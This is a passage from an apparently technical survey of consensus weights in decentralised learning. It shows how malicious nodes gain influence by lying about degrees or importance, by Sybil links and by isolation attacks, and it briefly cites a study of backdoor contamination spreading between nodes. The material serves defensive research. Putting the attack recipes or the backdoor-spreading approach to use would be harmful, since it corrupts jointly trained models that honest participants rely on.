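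| 50 nodes, 200 links | 34.0 | 19.1 | 18.4 | 9.7 |

On the larger network, Metropolis weights, which require only the neighbours' degrees, are almost as fast as the best shared weight for all links, which requires the eigenvalues of the whole graph. Optimising each link's weight separately doubles the speed, but somebody must first collect the full network and solve the optimisation problem. A shared weight does worst when a few links form a bottleneck. Xiao and Boyd note that for two fully linked groups joined by a single link, the optimal weights can be faster by an arbitrarily large factor as the groups grow.

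Two networks can't show how a rule behaves in general. Olshevsky (2016), in *Fast Algorithms for Distributed Optimization and Hypothesis Testing*, collects guarantees that hold for every connected network of n nodes. They concern the squared error, the sum of the nodes' squared distances from the average, and the number of rounds until it falls to a fraction ε of its starting value:

- With a fixed weight of 1/(2d_max), the number of rounds is at most of order n² d_max log(1/ε).
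- With lazy Metropolis weights, it is at most of order n² log(1/ε).
- With lazy Metropolis weights and an extra momentum step, it is at most of order U log(1/ε), where U is an upper bound on n that all nodes know.

If one node links to most of the others, d_max is close to n and the first guarantee grows with the cube of the network's size, while the second grows with its square. Olshevsky argues informally that giving well-connected neighbours less weight helps because groups of nodes with many links among themselves would otherwise be slow to change their values.

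The proof of the second guarantee uses the random walk again. A walker that moves with probabilities 1/max(d_i, d_j) needs at most 6n² steps on average to get from any node to any other. The lazy walker stands still half the time, so it needs at most 12n². When a walker reaches every node this quickly, its position soon depends little on where it started, and Olshevsky uses standard results to convert this into a spectral gap of more than 1/(71n²).

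These are worst-case bounds, and actual networks can converge far faster. For 100 nodes, the second guarantee allows up to 370,000 rounds to reduce the squared error by a factor of e. A ring of 100 nodes, which is itself a slow network, needs about 500 with lazy Metropolis weights. However, the ring's gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n², so no guarantee that covers all networks can have a better power of n for this kind of averaging.

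The momentum step gets round that limit by using memory. After each lazy Metropolis average, a node moves a little further in the direction in which its average has just changed:

x_i(new) = y_i(new) + (1 − 2/(9U + 1)) · (y_i(new) − y_i(old))

Here y_i is the node's lazy Metropolis average. If U is within a constant factor of n, the time now grows only in proportion to n. This is close to the best possible, since information needs n − 1 rounds to cross a line of n nodes. The method does require one piece of global knowledge, a rough estimate of n. Olshevsky remarks that if nodes drop out, the original count stays within a factor of five of the number remaining until more than 80% have gone.

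### Weights for nodes of unequal importance

To build their row-stochastic matrix with intentionally unequal shares, Liu and colleagues give each node i a fixed importance λ_i (here not an eigenvalue), scaled so that the importances sum to n. They then adapt the rule so that node i's share in the final value is λ_i/n. Neighbours exchange their importances along with their degrees, and node i gives neighbour j the weight

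W_ij = ((1 − ε)/d_i) · min(1, λ_j d_i/(λ_i d_j))

and keeps the rest. The number ε, between 0 and 1, now sets how lazy the averaging is. Multiplying both sides by λ_i gives

λ_i W_ij = (1 − ε) · min(λ_i/d_i, λ_j/d_j)

The right-hand side stays the same when i and j are swapped, so λ_i W_ij = λ_j W_ji. This is the balance condition from the random walk, and it makes the shares proportional to the importances. The matrix is row-stochastic by design, and its columns sum to one only if all the λ_i are equal. With equal importances and ε = 1/2, the formula reduces to the lazy Metropolis weight.

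Suppose the centre of the star should count as much as the three leaves together. Its importance is then 2 and each leaf's is 2/3. With ε = 1/2, the centre gives each leaf a weight of 1/6 and itself 1/2, while each leaf gives the centre 1/2 and itself 1/2. The centre's column sums to 2 and each leaf's to 2/3. If the centre starts at 10 and the leaves at 0, all nodes reach 5 after one round, which is the average of the starting values with a weight of 1/2 on the centre and 1/6 on each leaf.

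Liu and colleagues compare this approach with the doubly stochastic one, which puts the importances into the error functions instead. They use gradient tracking, a variant of decentralised training in which each node also keeps a running estimate of the whole network's gradient. Both error bounds fall at the same rate as the number of rounds grows, but their constants differ.

The difference comes from how disagreement between nodes affects training. A heavy node (one with a large λ_i) does more damage than a light one when it computes its gradient at the wrong model, so disagreement should be measured by weighting each node's distance from the shared model by λ_i. With symmetric weights, a light node can pass its deviation on to a heavy neighbour, where it counts for more. The row-stochastic matrix limits this because a heavy node gives a light neighbour less weight than that neighbour gives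 it. Each round of averaging then shrinks the weighted disagreement at least at the rate given by the spectral gap.

In Liu and colleagues' bounds, doubly stochastic mixing therefore carries extra factors of up to λ_max/λ_min and λ_max², where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest importances. It also requires smaller training steps. According to their theorem, the row-stochastic matrix converges faster if its spectral gap is at least as large as that of the doubly stochastic matrix, or at least (1 + c)/√λ_max times as large, for some unspecified positive constant c. If λ_max is 4, for example, a little more than half the gap may be enough.

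This condition is easier to meet in networks where degrees are proportional to importances and every link touches at least one well-connected node. The star in the example has both properties. Its row-stochastic matrix has a gap of 1/2, compared with 1/6 for lazy Metropolis weights.

Experimental results are consistent with the theory. On least-squares problems with 16, 32 and 64 nodes, the row-stochastic method converged faster and ended closer to the optimum, and its advantage grew as the nodes' importances became more uneven. It also reached a lower training loss on an image classifier with 16 and 32 nodes, in some cases with the smaller spectral gap of the two methods. The mathematical comparison is between upper bounds for one family of algorithms on networks with two-way links, and Liu and colleagues caution that extra communication rounds or acceleration might change the outcome. The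 two approaches are the same when all nodes have equal importance.

### What the rule takes on trust

The proof of double stochasticity assumes that both ends of a link apply the same formula to the same two degrees and use the result as the link's weight. Even honest nodes can break these assumptions by accident.

True degrees are the hardest to verify because a node sees only its own links. It has to accept whatever degree a neighbour reports, and a malicious neighbour may report a false one.

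Links must also work in both directions. Suppose leaf 2 receives the centre's message in some round, but its message to the centre is lost, and the centre adds the missing 1/4 to its own weight. The centre's column for that round then sums to 5/4 and leaf 2's to 3/4, so the round changes the average. Permanently one-way links need different methods, which allow uneven weights and correct for them.

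Nodes need to use the same formula, but at least three go by the name Metropolis: one with the extra 1, one without it, and a lazy version. If leaf 2 uses 1/max(d_i, d_j) while every other node on the star adds the 1, leaf 2 gives the centre's value a weight of 1/3, but the centre gives leaf 2's value a weight of 1/4. Leaf 2's share in the final value falls from 25% to 20%, and the other three nodes' shares rise to about 27% each. All rows still sum to one and the nodes still agree, so they can't detect the mistake from their own calculations.

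When links change, neighbours must also update their weights together. If leaf 4 leaves the star, the centre's degree drops to 2 and the correct weight on the remaining links becomes 1/3. If the centre switches to 1/3 while leaves 2 and 3 still use 1/4, the centre's share is 3/11 and each leaf's is 4/11, instead of a third each. Keeping the old weights would keep the shares equal, provided that the centre adds leaf 4's former weight to its weight on its own value, because the weights on the surviving links would still match. The new weights may speed up convergence, but they guarantee equal shares only once both ends of every link have adopted them.

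## What a malicious node gains by lying about its degree or its links

Honest nodes compute Metropolis weights from the degrees their neighbours report, so a malicious neighbour can try to raise its weight with a false report. Wu et al. point this out in a footnote and suggest that nodes first map the network with a procedure that tolerates malicious participants. He et al. consider the damage limited, because no report can give a neighbour of node i a weight above 1/(d_i + 1). Gaucher et al. repeat this argument and call the rule robust to corrupted nodes. The limit holds for false degrees, but malicious nodes can still add links, which can do far more damage because honest nodes count those links in their own degrees.

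### False degree reports

If malicious node j reports the degree r to honest node i, node i gives it the weight

W_ij = 1/(max(d_i, r) + 1)

Node i counts its own neighbours to get d_i. Whatever degree j reports, the maximum of the two degrees is at least d_i, so the weight cannot exceed 1/(d_i + 1).

Suppose node i has 9 neighbours and node j has 19. If j reports its degree truthfully, i gives it a weight of 1/20, or 0.05. Reporting 9 doubles this to 0.10, and reporting 1 does not raise it further. If j has no more neighbours than i, it cannot increase its weight by lying about its degree. On the four-node star, a malicious centre that reports a degree of 1 raises its weight at each leaf from 1/4 to 1/2. A malicious leaf gains nothing by under-reporting.

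A malicious node that over-reports its degree only reduces its own influence. If node j claims 99 neighbours, node i gives j a weight of 0.01 and adds the difference to its own self-weight. Node j can also report a different degree to each neighbour, but each neighbour uses the report only for its own link to j, so the other links keep their weights.

The cap equals the weight j would receive under the equal-neighbour rule. An honest node with m malicious neighbours therefore gives them at most m/(d_i + 1) in total. Wu and colleagues use the same bound. Their filtering rule requires the weights it might discard to total less than one third, and they show that Metropolis weights meet this condition if malicious nodes make up less than a third of the neighbourhood, counting the node itself. The bound depends only on the node's own degree, so it holds despite the false reports described in their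 footnote.

A node gains most from understating its degree when it has many poorly connected neighbours. In a star with 100 leaves, a truthful centre receives a total weight of about 0.99 from the leaves. If it reports a degree of 1, each leaf gives it a weight of 1/2 and the total rises to 50.

A milder attacker might follow the rest of the protocol and only want its own data to count more. If the centre of the four-node star reports a degree of 1 but uses the correct weight of 1/4 for each leaf, the mixing matrix becomes exactly the equal-neighbour matrix, and the centre's share rises from 25% to 40%.

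A node that intends to do harm can simply send extreme values, and plain averaging fails even if the weight on them is small. The size of the malicious weight matters once honest nodes use a robust aggregation rule, since such rules tolerate only a limited amount. Gaucher and colleagues guarantee that one round of their practical rule brings honest nodes closer to their average if

4b < μ_2

Here b is the largest malicious weight at any honest node, and μ_2 is the smallest positive eigenvalue of the honest network's Laplacian, which measures how well connected that network is. If μ_2 is 0.3, a malicious weight of 0.05 satisfies the condition and one of 0.10 does not. The lie in the example above could move a network outside the guarantee. Anyone who relies on such a condition should calculate b from the cap instead of from the reported degrees.

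None of these papers measures the effect of false degree reports in an experiment. He and colleagues take the network and its weights as given. One of their test networks is a grid of nine honest nodes that wraps around at its edges. The malicious nodes in it had fewer neighbours than the honest nodes they were attached to, so under-reporting their degree would have gained them nothing. Wu and colleagues build Metropolis weights for the whole network in their main experiments, then attack only the contents of messages. Gaucher and colleagues give every link a weight of 1, which requires no degree reports.

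### Why the weights among honest nodes stay balanced

A false degree can make the full mixing matrix lose its double stochasticity, since the two ends of the liar's links may use different weights. What matters for honest training is the balance among the honest nodes. To study it, He and colleagues define an honest-only matrix, written H here. It keeps the weights between honest nodes and adds each node's malicious weight δ_i to the weight on its own value:

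H_ij = W_ij for two different honest nodes i and j

H_ii = W_ii + δ_i

This matrix would result if every honest node replaced each malicious message with its own current model. Plain averaging does not make this replacement, but a defence can aim for it. The virtual mixing matrix that Wu and colleagues derive for their filtering rule is the same matrix.

He and colleagues show that H is doubly stochastic when honest nodes use non-negative weights, each honest node's weights sum to one, and any two honest neighbours give each other the same weight.

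1. All entries of H are non-negative, because they are sums of non-negative weights.
2. Row i of H contains node i's weights for its honest neighbours, its own weight and δ_i. Together these are all the weights that node i assigns, so they sum to one.
3. H is symmetric, because honest neighbours use matching weights and the additions affect only the diagonal. Each column therefore has the same sum as the matching row, which is one.

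The three conditions don't restrict what malicious nodes do with their own rows. Metropolis weights satisfy them even when malicious nodes lie, because two honest neighbours compute their shared weight from their own degrees, which both report truthfully. If the honest nodes form a connected network, H also has a positive spectral gap, so averaging with it would bring them to the plain average of their own values.

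On the four-node star with a malicious leaf 4, the honest-only matrix is:

| | Centre | Leaf 2 | Leaf 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Leaf 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Leaf 3 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Column sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If leaf 4 reports its true degree of 1, the centre gives it 1/4 and keeps 1/4 for itself. If it reports 9, the centre gives it 1/10 and keeps 2/5. The two weights add up to 1/2 in both cases, so H is the same. In general, H_ii is one minus the weights that node i gives to its honest neighbours, and malicious degree reports don't affect those weights. False degrees therefore change the weight given to malicious messages but don't change the honest-only matrix.

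A malicious node may still be able to disturb the balance for a while by connecting and disconnecting. Each change alters an honest node's degree, so its weights don't match those of its honest neighbours until both sides have updated them. Honest neighbours can avoid this by confirming a new weight with each other before either uses it.

### What a map of the network can establish

The mapping procedure that Wu and colleagues refer to comes from Nesterenko and Tixeuil's *Discovering Network Topology in the Presence of Byzantine Faults*. Each node initially knows only its own neighbours and must learn the rest of the network from messages that may pass through malicious nodes. The procedure uses no digital signatures and does not require messages to arrive within a known time, but it does require a known upper limit k on the number of malicious nodes.

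Nesterenko and Tixeuil distinguish two versions of the problem. In the weak version, either all honest nodes learn the network or at least one of them detects that something is wrong. This is possible only if the network stays connected after the removal of any k nodes. The strong version requires all honest nodes to learn the network whatever the malicious ones do, which is possible only if the network stays connected after the removal of any 2k nodes.

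In the algorithm for the weak version, every node sends out a list of its neighbours, which the others store and forward. Each pair of nodes has at least one connecting path without malicious nodes, so if a list is altered, some node eventually receives both the true and the altered versions. A node raises an alarm when it receives two different lists for the same node, or when two nodes on its map have too few separate paths between them. The second check catches invented nodes, because every path to them must pass through one of the k malicious nodes.

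The algorithm for the strong version accepts a list only after identical copies have arrived over enough separate paths. With a single malicious node, two paths that share no intermediate node are enough, since the malicious node can be on only one of them. The number of messages grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of nodes, n, so a network of 100 nodes could need on the order of 100 million. The weak version needs fewer messages, on the order of n³ times the largest number of neighbours any node has.

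Solving either version does not fully determine a malicious node's degree. Nesterenko and Tixeuil prove that no solution to the strong problem can always confirm that a link exists if either end is malicious. They compare two networks that differ only in whether nodes q and r have a link. In the network without the link, q is malicious and claims that it exists, while r truthfully denies it. In the network with the link, q truthfully reports it, while r is malicious and denies it. All other nodes receive the same messages in both networks, so they cannot tell which one they are in and must leave the link off the map.

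Every link of a malicious node has at least one malicious end, so the map can show too few of that node's links. This is the error a malicious node tries to cause by under-reporting. Counting every claimed link would prevent a malicious node from hiding its links, but it would also let malicious nodes inflate the degrees of honest ones.

The weak version does better if it finishes without an alarm, because the map can then miss only links between two malicious nodes. But a malicious node can trigger an alarm at any time by sending out contradictory lists. The alarm need not reveal who lied, and it leaves honest nodes without a guaranteed map.

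Mapping also offers the least benefit in networks where nodes have many neighbours, which is where it works best. To tolerate ten malicious nodes, the strong version needs every node to have at least 21 neighbours. The Metropolis cap then limits each malicious neighbour's weight to 1/22, or about 4.5%, without any map. If nodes lie only about their degrees, the cap is a more convincing answer than mapping to the problem Wu and colleagues raise.

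### Extra links and fake identities

The cap 1/(d_i + 1) applies to each malicious neighbour separately. If a node has h honest and m malicious neighbours, the malicious ones can together receive up to

m/(h + m + 1)

This fraction approaches one as m grows. One machine can supply many of these neighbours as fake nodes in a Sybil attack. He and colleagues note that truly decentralised defences against this attack are difficult and sometimes rely on elaborate systems, such as blockchains or checks that each participant is a distinct person. Mapping the network does not solve the problem either, because a fake identity with its own links to honest nodes looks like any other node on the map and so counts towards the limit k.

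Extra links to malicious nodes also reduce the weights between honest nodes. If two honest neighbours each have degree 3 and no malicious neighbours, the Metropolis formula gives the link between them a weight of 1/4. If each then gains 16 malicious neighbours, their degrees rise to 19 and that weight falls to 1/20. Each node's malicious neighbours then receive a combined weight of up to 16/20.

The honest-only matrix stays doubly stochastic, but the nodes' values converge more slowly. Four honest nodes that are all linked to one another reach their exact average in one round with weights of 1/4. After each gains 16 malicious links, the honest-only matrix reduces their distance from the average by only a fifth per round, so they need 11 rounds to bring it below a tenth of its starting value. This is the best case, in which a defence neutralises every malicious message.

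An honest node can lose weight on a link even if it has no malicious neighbours. If only one of two honest neighbours gains 16 links, it truthfully reports a degree of 19, and both ends of the link switch to 1/20. Malicious nodes can exploit this where a single link joins two parts of the network. Suppose one link joins two groups of ten honest nodes, and each node is linked to every other node in its group. The nodes at the ends of that link have degree 10, so the link has weight 1/11. If one of them accepts 90 fake neighbours, the weight drops to 1/101, and so do the weights on that node's links to its own group.

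Whether any defence can still work depends on the number of malicious links as well as the speed of averaging. Gaucher and colleagues prove that if 2b is at least μ_2, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on every network with those values of b and μ_2. Suppose the four fully linked honest nodes each have m malicious neighbours, and every link has weight w. Then μ_2 is 4w and b is mw, so 2b is less than μ_2 only if m is less than 2, whatever the value of w. Two malicious neighbours per honest node are therefore too many for this kind of guarantee.

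Fake nodes can do harm even without direct links to honest ones. In an example from He and colleagues, two fully linked honest groups, A and B, are joined by one link, and a single malicious node has a link to each group. All nodes in A hold the value 0. In the first scenario, all nodes in B also hold 0, and the malicious node pretends to connect A to another group like B whose members hold 1. In the second, B holds 1 and the invented group holds 0. Nodes in A cannot distinguish the two scenarios, because in both they appear to have one neighbouring group holding 0 and one holding 1. The true average is 0 in the first scenario and 0.5 in the second, so any algorithm must make a substantial error in at least one of them.

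In that example the malicious node has only two links. When the groups are large, the Metropolis weight on each link is tiny, and the malicious node gains nothing by lying about its degree because it has fewer neighbours than the honest nodes next to it. It succeeds because the only honest link between the groups has as small a weight as its own links.

### A public limit on the number of neighbours

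The fixed weight proposed by He and colleagues is 1/(d_max + 1), where d_max is a public limit on the number of neighbours. Malicious nodes therefore have no degree reports to falsify, and extra links don't change the weights between honest nodes. The table compares the two rules for an honest node with three honest neighbours, assuming that all honest nodes gain the same number of malicious links and that d_max is 19.

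| Malicious links per honest node | Metropolis: weight on each honest neighbour | Metropolis: largest malicious weight | Fixed: weight on each honest neighbour | Fixed: malicious weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

With the fixed rule, honest nodes exchange information from the start as slowly as they would under Metropolis weights after the largest possible attack. In return, a few malicious links carry much less weight. The ratio of a malicious link's weight to an honest link's is the same for both rules in this table because all honest nodes have equal degrees. When degrees differ, the fixed rule has an advantage because it never gives a malicious link more weight than an honest one. Under Metropolis weights, a node with 9 neighbours gives an honest neighbour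 of degree 19 a weight of 0.05, while a malicious neighbour can obtain 0.10.

The limit only helps if it is enforced. With d_max = 9, a node that accepts 12 neighbours would have to give itself a weight of 1 − 12/10 = −0.2, and a doubly stochastic matrix can't have negative entries. Hardware may enforce the limit, as with Bluetooth. On the internet, an honest node can count its own links and refuse new ones once it reaches d_max. But malicious nodes that connect early may take the places of honest ones, and a high limit still lets them form many links.

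Nodes can also limit each node to d_max links and use Metropolis weights. The weight between honest neighbours then never falls below 1/(d_max + 1) and is higher when both have fewer than d_max links, although malicious neighbours benefit from the higher weights too. He et al. do not claim that either of their constructions is optimal, and they leave the best choice of weights open.

### When nodes declare their own importance

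Some systems intentionally give nodes unequal shares, for example because one has more data or a better sensor. If each node declares its own importance, a malicious node can exaggerate it. Kailkhura, Brahma and Varshney (2015), in *Consensus based Detection in the Presence of Data Falsification Attacks*, study this problem in a network of sensors that must decide together whether a signal is present. Each node starts with a measurement and repeatedly updates its value:

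x_i(new) = x_i + (ε/w_i) Σ_j (x_j − x_i)

The sum runs over node i's neighbours, ε is a small step size and w_i is the importance that node i assigns to itself. A node with a large w_i moves only slightly towards its neighbours, while they keep moving towards it. All nodes end up with the average of the starting values weighted by the w_i. If three nodes have importance 1 and a fourth claims 10, the fourth node's starting value gets 10/13 of the weight, or about 77%. If it claims 100, it gets about 97%.

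Honest node i gives each neighbour the weight ε/w_i, which doesn't depend on the neighbour's importance. A limit on the malicious weight in honest rows therefore still holds when a malicious node lies about its importance. But the liar's share in the final value can get arbitrarily close to 100%, because the lie reduces how far the liar itself moves.

The same is true of the weighted Metropolis rule that Liu and colleagues use. They don't consider malicious nodes, but the effect of a false importance follows from their formula. Node i gives node j the weight (1 − ε)/d_i, where ε is now the laziness of the averaging, times a factor of at most 1. The weight therefore cannot exceed (1 − ε)/d_i, whatever importance and degree j claims. On the four-node star with ε = 1/2 and equal importances, the centre gives each leaf 1/6, which is already the maximum. If leaf 4 claims an importance of 10, the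 centre still gives it 1/6, but the weight leaf 4 gives the centre under the formula falls from 1/6 to 1/60, and leaf 4's share rises from 25% to 77%. Nodes are supposed to scale their importances to sum to n, but the rule uses only ratios between neighbours, so no node can check the sum from its own calculations.

A malicious node could also refuse to move under the ordinary Metropolis rule, but others could detect this more easily than a lie about its importance. Kailkhura and colleagues argue that existing techniques can identify nodes that break the update rule, whereas an honest node might have picked the same importance as a malicious one. A node that claims to hold 10,000 training examples instead of 100 is similarly hard to detect, since its neighbours cannot see its data.

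The numerical example only partly tests this lie. Two of six nodes were malicious and used an importance of 1.1 instead of 1, which raised their combined share from 33% to 35%. They also falsified their measurements half the time. Detection became much worse, but the example does not separate the two causes, and the change in importance was probably too small to matter much.

As a remedy, Kailkhura and colleagues let a node's neighbours set its importance. Node i then updates its value with

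x_i(new) = x_i + ε Σ_j w_j (x_j − x_i)

which leads to the same weighted average if ε is small enough. The importance w_j now determines how strongly node j's neighbours move towards it, so j can no longer raise its share by declaring a higher number. To reduce an honest node's share unnoticed, malicious nodes would need to be a majority of its neighbours.

The remedy requires all neighbours of a node to assign it the same importance, but they may have no direct way to agree on one. On the star, the three leaves would have to agree on the importance of the centre, but every message between them passes through the centre.

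## What malicious messages do once the weights are fixed

Honest nodes can agree on a doubly stochastic matrix and apply it exactly, but a malicious node need not follow its own row. In the model of He and colleagues, malicious nodes may take part in setting the weights and then use different ones during training. The damage depends on what they send and on how much weight their honest neighbours give it.

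### A node that never moves

The simplest attack is to send the same value in every round. In the four-node star with Metropolis weights, suppose the three honest nodes start at 0 and the malicious leaf 4 always sends 100. The centre gives leaf 4 a weight of 1/4, so the centre's value rises to 25 in the first round. The values of leaves 2 and 3 start to rise one round later.

| Round | Centre | Leaves 2 and 3 | Leaf 4 |
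|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 25 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 31.3 | 6.3 | 100 |
| 3 | 35.9 | 12.5 | 100 |
| 10 | 60.6 | 46.1 | 100 |
| 50 | 97.5 | 96.6 | 100 |

All the honest nodes end at 100. If leaf 4 had followed the protocol, the four nodes would have agreed on 25.

The matrix in use differs from the agreed one in a single row. Leaf 4 should give weight 1/4 to the centre and 3/4 to itself, but it gives itself all the weight. The rows still sum to one, so the nodes still reach agreement. However, the centre's column now sums to 3/4 and leaf 4's to 5/4, and the stationary weights become 0 for each honest node and 1 for leaf 4.

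A smaller weight only slows the attack. If the centre gives leaf 4 a weight of 1/100 and adds the difference to its own weight, the honest nodes' average still converges to 100, but it takes about 210 rounds to get halfway there instead of ten. The attacker can also speed up the attack by sending a more extreme value. With the original weight of 1/4, a first message of 400 moves the centre from 0 to 100 in one round.

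Honest nodes may not recover by continuing to train. Many convergence proofs let the step size shrink towards zero. *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes* (Sundaram and Gharesifard, 2016) proves that, under this condition, a single node that keeps its value fixed makes all honest nodes converge to that value, even though they keep taking gradient steps.

With a constant step size, the honest nodes' own data keep pulling them back from the attacker's value. Suppose each honest node has the quadratic error from earlier with its best model at 0, and leaf 4 keeps sending 100. The centre settles at about 54 and the other leaves at about 37 when η = 0.1, compared with about 90 and 87 when η = 0.01. Smaller steps help honest nodes agree more closely, but here they also bring the nodes closer to the attacker's value.

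The leaves end up further from 100 than the centre does because the malicious value reaches them only through the centre, and training weakens it on the way. Pan and Tang (2026), in *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, describe this effect with a model adapted from epidemiology. They study backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. In each round, averaging spreads the contamination one link further, honest training removes a fixed fraction of it, and malicious nodes add more. If training removes 10% per round, their long-run upper bound for a node three links from the source is 81% of the bound for a direct neighbour. They note that contamination in a real neural network fades less regularly.

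A malicious node can also do harm by sending nothing, since a single silent neighbour can stop honest nodes that wait for a message from every neighbour. Gaucher and colleagues suggest that a node proceed once the missing messages have a total weight of at most b. The node may then leave out honest neighbours that are slow, so the theoretical guarantee holds only for a smaller malicious weight.

### Malicious weight as the measure of influence

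The honest-only matrix H separates what honest nodes do from what malicious nodes add. Write y_im for the message that malicious node m sends to honest node i. Plain averaging then gives

x_i(new) = Σ_j H_ij x_j + Σ_m W_im (y_im − x_i)

The first sum runs over the honest nodes and the second over node i's malicious neighbours. Since H is doubly stochastic, the first sum leaves the honest average unchanged, so only the second can shift it. In the first round on the star, the second sum is 1/4 · 100 = 25 at the centre and zero at the honest leaves, so the average of the three honest nodes rises by 25/3.

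The attacker chooses the message y_im, but honest node i multiplies it by a weight that the attacker can no longer change. The number of malicious nodes does not appear in the formula, so two malicious neighbours that each have a weight of 0.05 and send the same message have the same effect as one that sends it with a weight of 0.10.

He and colleagues therefore call the malicious share of all nodes irrelevant in a decentralised network. On a ring of 100 nodes with all weights equal to 1/3, a single malicious node has a weight of 1/3 at each of its two neighbours. If all 100 nodes are linked to one another with weights of 1/100, ten malicious nodes together have a weight of only 1/10 at each honest node. The malicious share of all nodes matches the malicious weight at each honest node only when every node is linked to every other with equal weights.

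The upper bound b leaves out some of this detail. On the ring, two honest nodes have a malicious weight of 1/3 and the other 97 have none, but b is 1/3 for the whole network. He and colleagues believe that an average over the honest nodes could replace the maximum in their guarantee, but they do not prove it.

Malicious weight also depends on where the malicious nodes are. Suppose 100 nodes have 20 neighbours each and ten are malicious. If the malicious nodes are scattered at random, an honest node has two malicious neighbours on average, but an attacker that can choose their positions can place all ten next to one honest node. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* points out that defences for fixed networks must then prepare every node to have all the malicious nodes as neighbours. This greatly reduces performance, because honest nodes also have to restrict many more honest messages.

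### Cancelling the pull of honest neighbours

An attacker that always sends 100 when the other values are near 0 is easy to notice, but a subtler one can use the known weights to cancel what an honest node would have learned from its honest neighbours.

In the isolation attack that Wu and colleagues test, the malicious neighbours of node i choose their message so that i's weighted average equals its own current model. Node i then behaves as if it had received nothing. The dissensus attack of He and colleagues adds an adjustable strength ε. Every malicious neighbour of node i sends

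y_i = x_i − (ε/δ_i) Σ_j W_ij (x_j − x_i)

The sum over i's honest neighbours is the distance they would move node i. Dividing by the malicious weight δ_i makes the message strong enough to oppose that movement. With ε = 1, the message cancels the movement completely, which is the isolation attack.

Suppose the centre of the star holds 2, leaves 2 and 3 hold 6 and 10, and leaf 4 is malicious. The honest leaves would raise the centre's value by 1/4 · 4 + 1/4 · 8 = 3. To cancel this, leaf 4 sends 2 − 3/(1/4) = −10, so the centre computes (2 + 6 + 10 − 10)/4 = 2 and stays at its original value.

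Leaves 2 and 3 have no malicious neighbours, so they keep moving towards the centre. If leaf 4 repeats the attack every round with updated numbers, all three honest nodes end at the value 2, although their average was 6. Leaf 4 has then given the centre's starting value all the weight in the result, without promoting any value of its own.

With ε = 0.5, leaf 4 sends −4 and the centre moves to 3.5, half as far as it should. This message is harder to detect because it is closer to the centre's own model. With ε = 2, leaf 4 sends −22 and pushes the centre to −1, away from its honest neighbours. To carry out the attack, leaf 4 needs the current models of honest nodes it has no link to, so the attack relies on the pessimistic assumption that the attacker sees everything. The weights are easier to obtain because anyone who knows the degrees can compute them.

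An attacker that can reach every honest node can stop them all from moving by sending each one a different message. According to He and colleagues, plain averaging nevertheless finds the correct value on a fully connected network, because the disturbances at the honest nodes sum to zero. That zero sum keeps the honest nodes' average correct, and it would protect a server that adds up all the messages, but the nodes never reach the average if the attacker holds them in place.

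Wu and colleagues measured the effect on a simple classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Their network had two tightly linked groups, with ten honest and two malicious nodes in total. The honest nodes used plain averaging with Metropolis weights. In one version, all nodes had the same mix of digits, and in the other, each node had images of only one digit. The table gives the honest nodes' average accuracy.

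| What the malicious nodes send | Same mix of digits | One digit per node |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing harmful (no attack) | 91.71% | 91.73% |
| Messages that isolate each neighbour | 90.33% | 10.00% |
| Random noise around the honest neighbours' average | 16.09% | 15.79% |
| The honest neighbours' average with its sign reversed | 29.23% | 48.99% |
| A copy of a random honest neighbour's model | 91.71% | 91.66% |
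| Nodes train alone, without messages | 90.24% | 10.00% |

When each node had training data for only one digit, isolation reduced accuracy from 91.73% to 10.00%, the same as training alone. A node trained only on sevens labels every image "seven". If ten nodes are each trained on a different digit, their accuracies add up to 100%, so the average is 10%.

When all nodes had the same mix of digits, the same attack lowered accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, because each node could learn almost everything from its own data. A test with similar data at every node would therefore make isolation look nearly harmless. Crude noise did severe damage in both versions of the experiment, but a defence can recognise it more easily.

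### Why some attacks look like honest behaviour

Better aggregation rules can stop many of these attacks, but no rule can resist all of them and still give the right answer whenever everyone is honest. Sundaram and Gharesifard prove this for decentralised optimisation in general, and the difficulty appears even with four nodes.

Suppose three nodes on the star have their best model at 0, and leaf 4 follows the protocol with data whose best model is 100. The right answer is 25 if leaf 4 is honest, and 0 if it is malicious and has invented the data. The other nodes receive the same messages in both cases, so they must reach the same result, which is wrong in at least one of them. An algorithm that always finds the right answer when every node is honest would therefore let a malicious leaf choose the outcome. The leaf could move the result to 1,000, for example, by inventing data whose best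 model is 4,000.

Robust methods must therefore accept some error even when nobody attacks. The conflict is milder when honest nodes have similar data, since a node with a very different model is then more likely to be malicious.

A sparse network can make the same ambiguity much worse. The earlier example from He and colleagues, in which one malicious node invents a group of nodes, also proves that on some networks every algorithm fails. The members of the honest group A hold 0 and appear to have two neighbouring groups, one holding 0 and one holding 1, but cannot tell which is invented. The honest average is 0 if the group holding 1 is invented, and 0.5 if the group holding 0 is.

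To imitate a group, the malicious node runs the algorithm on its own computer for every invented member. It gives the algorithm the messages from the real groups and sends back the replies it produces. In both cases, the messages are the same in every round as those three honest groups would exchange.

The nodes in A must therefore compute the same value in both cases. The correct values are 0 and 0.5, so the computed value is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. More rounds or better calculations cannot help, because the messages are the same in both cases. The nodes in A also cannot rule out that all three groups are real, in which case the correct value would be 1/3.

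The attacker needs very few links. If each real group has 50 members, the malicious node has two of the network's 2,453 links, or less than 0.1%. The error does not shrink as the groups grow. Classical results on agreement with traitors concern networks in which a third of the participants are malicious, but here one malicious node among 101 is enough to cause this error.

The proof works only if A cannot check which participants exist. With a trusted list of participants and verifiable signatures, A could detect the invented group, but He and colleagues consider such a list unrealistic for general networks. The mapping procedure of Nesterenko and Tixeuil does not solve the problem either, because its strong version needs at least three separate routes between nodes to tolerate one malicious node, and only two lead out of A.

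Additional honest links between the groups would help. If A had two links to the real group and knew that at most one of its outside neighbours was malicious, it could trust the two that agreed. For this reason, He and colleagues recommend adding random links. In one of their test networks, where a single link joined two groups, adding a random link raised the spectral gap from 0.0154 to 0.0286.

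### How much malicious weight a network can tolerate

Gaucher and colleagues turn this kind of argument into the limit mentioned earlier, which compares the largest malicious weight b with the honest network's μ_2, also called its algebraic connectivity. If w_ij is the weight of the link between honest nodes i and j, then

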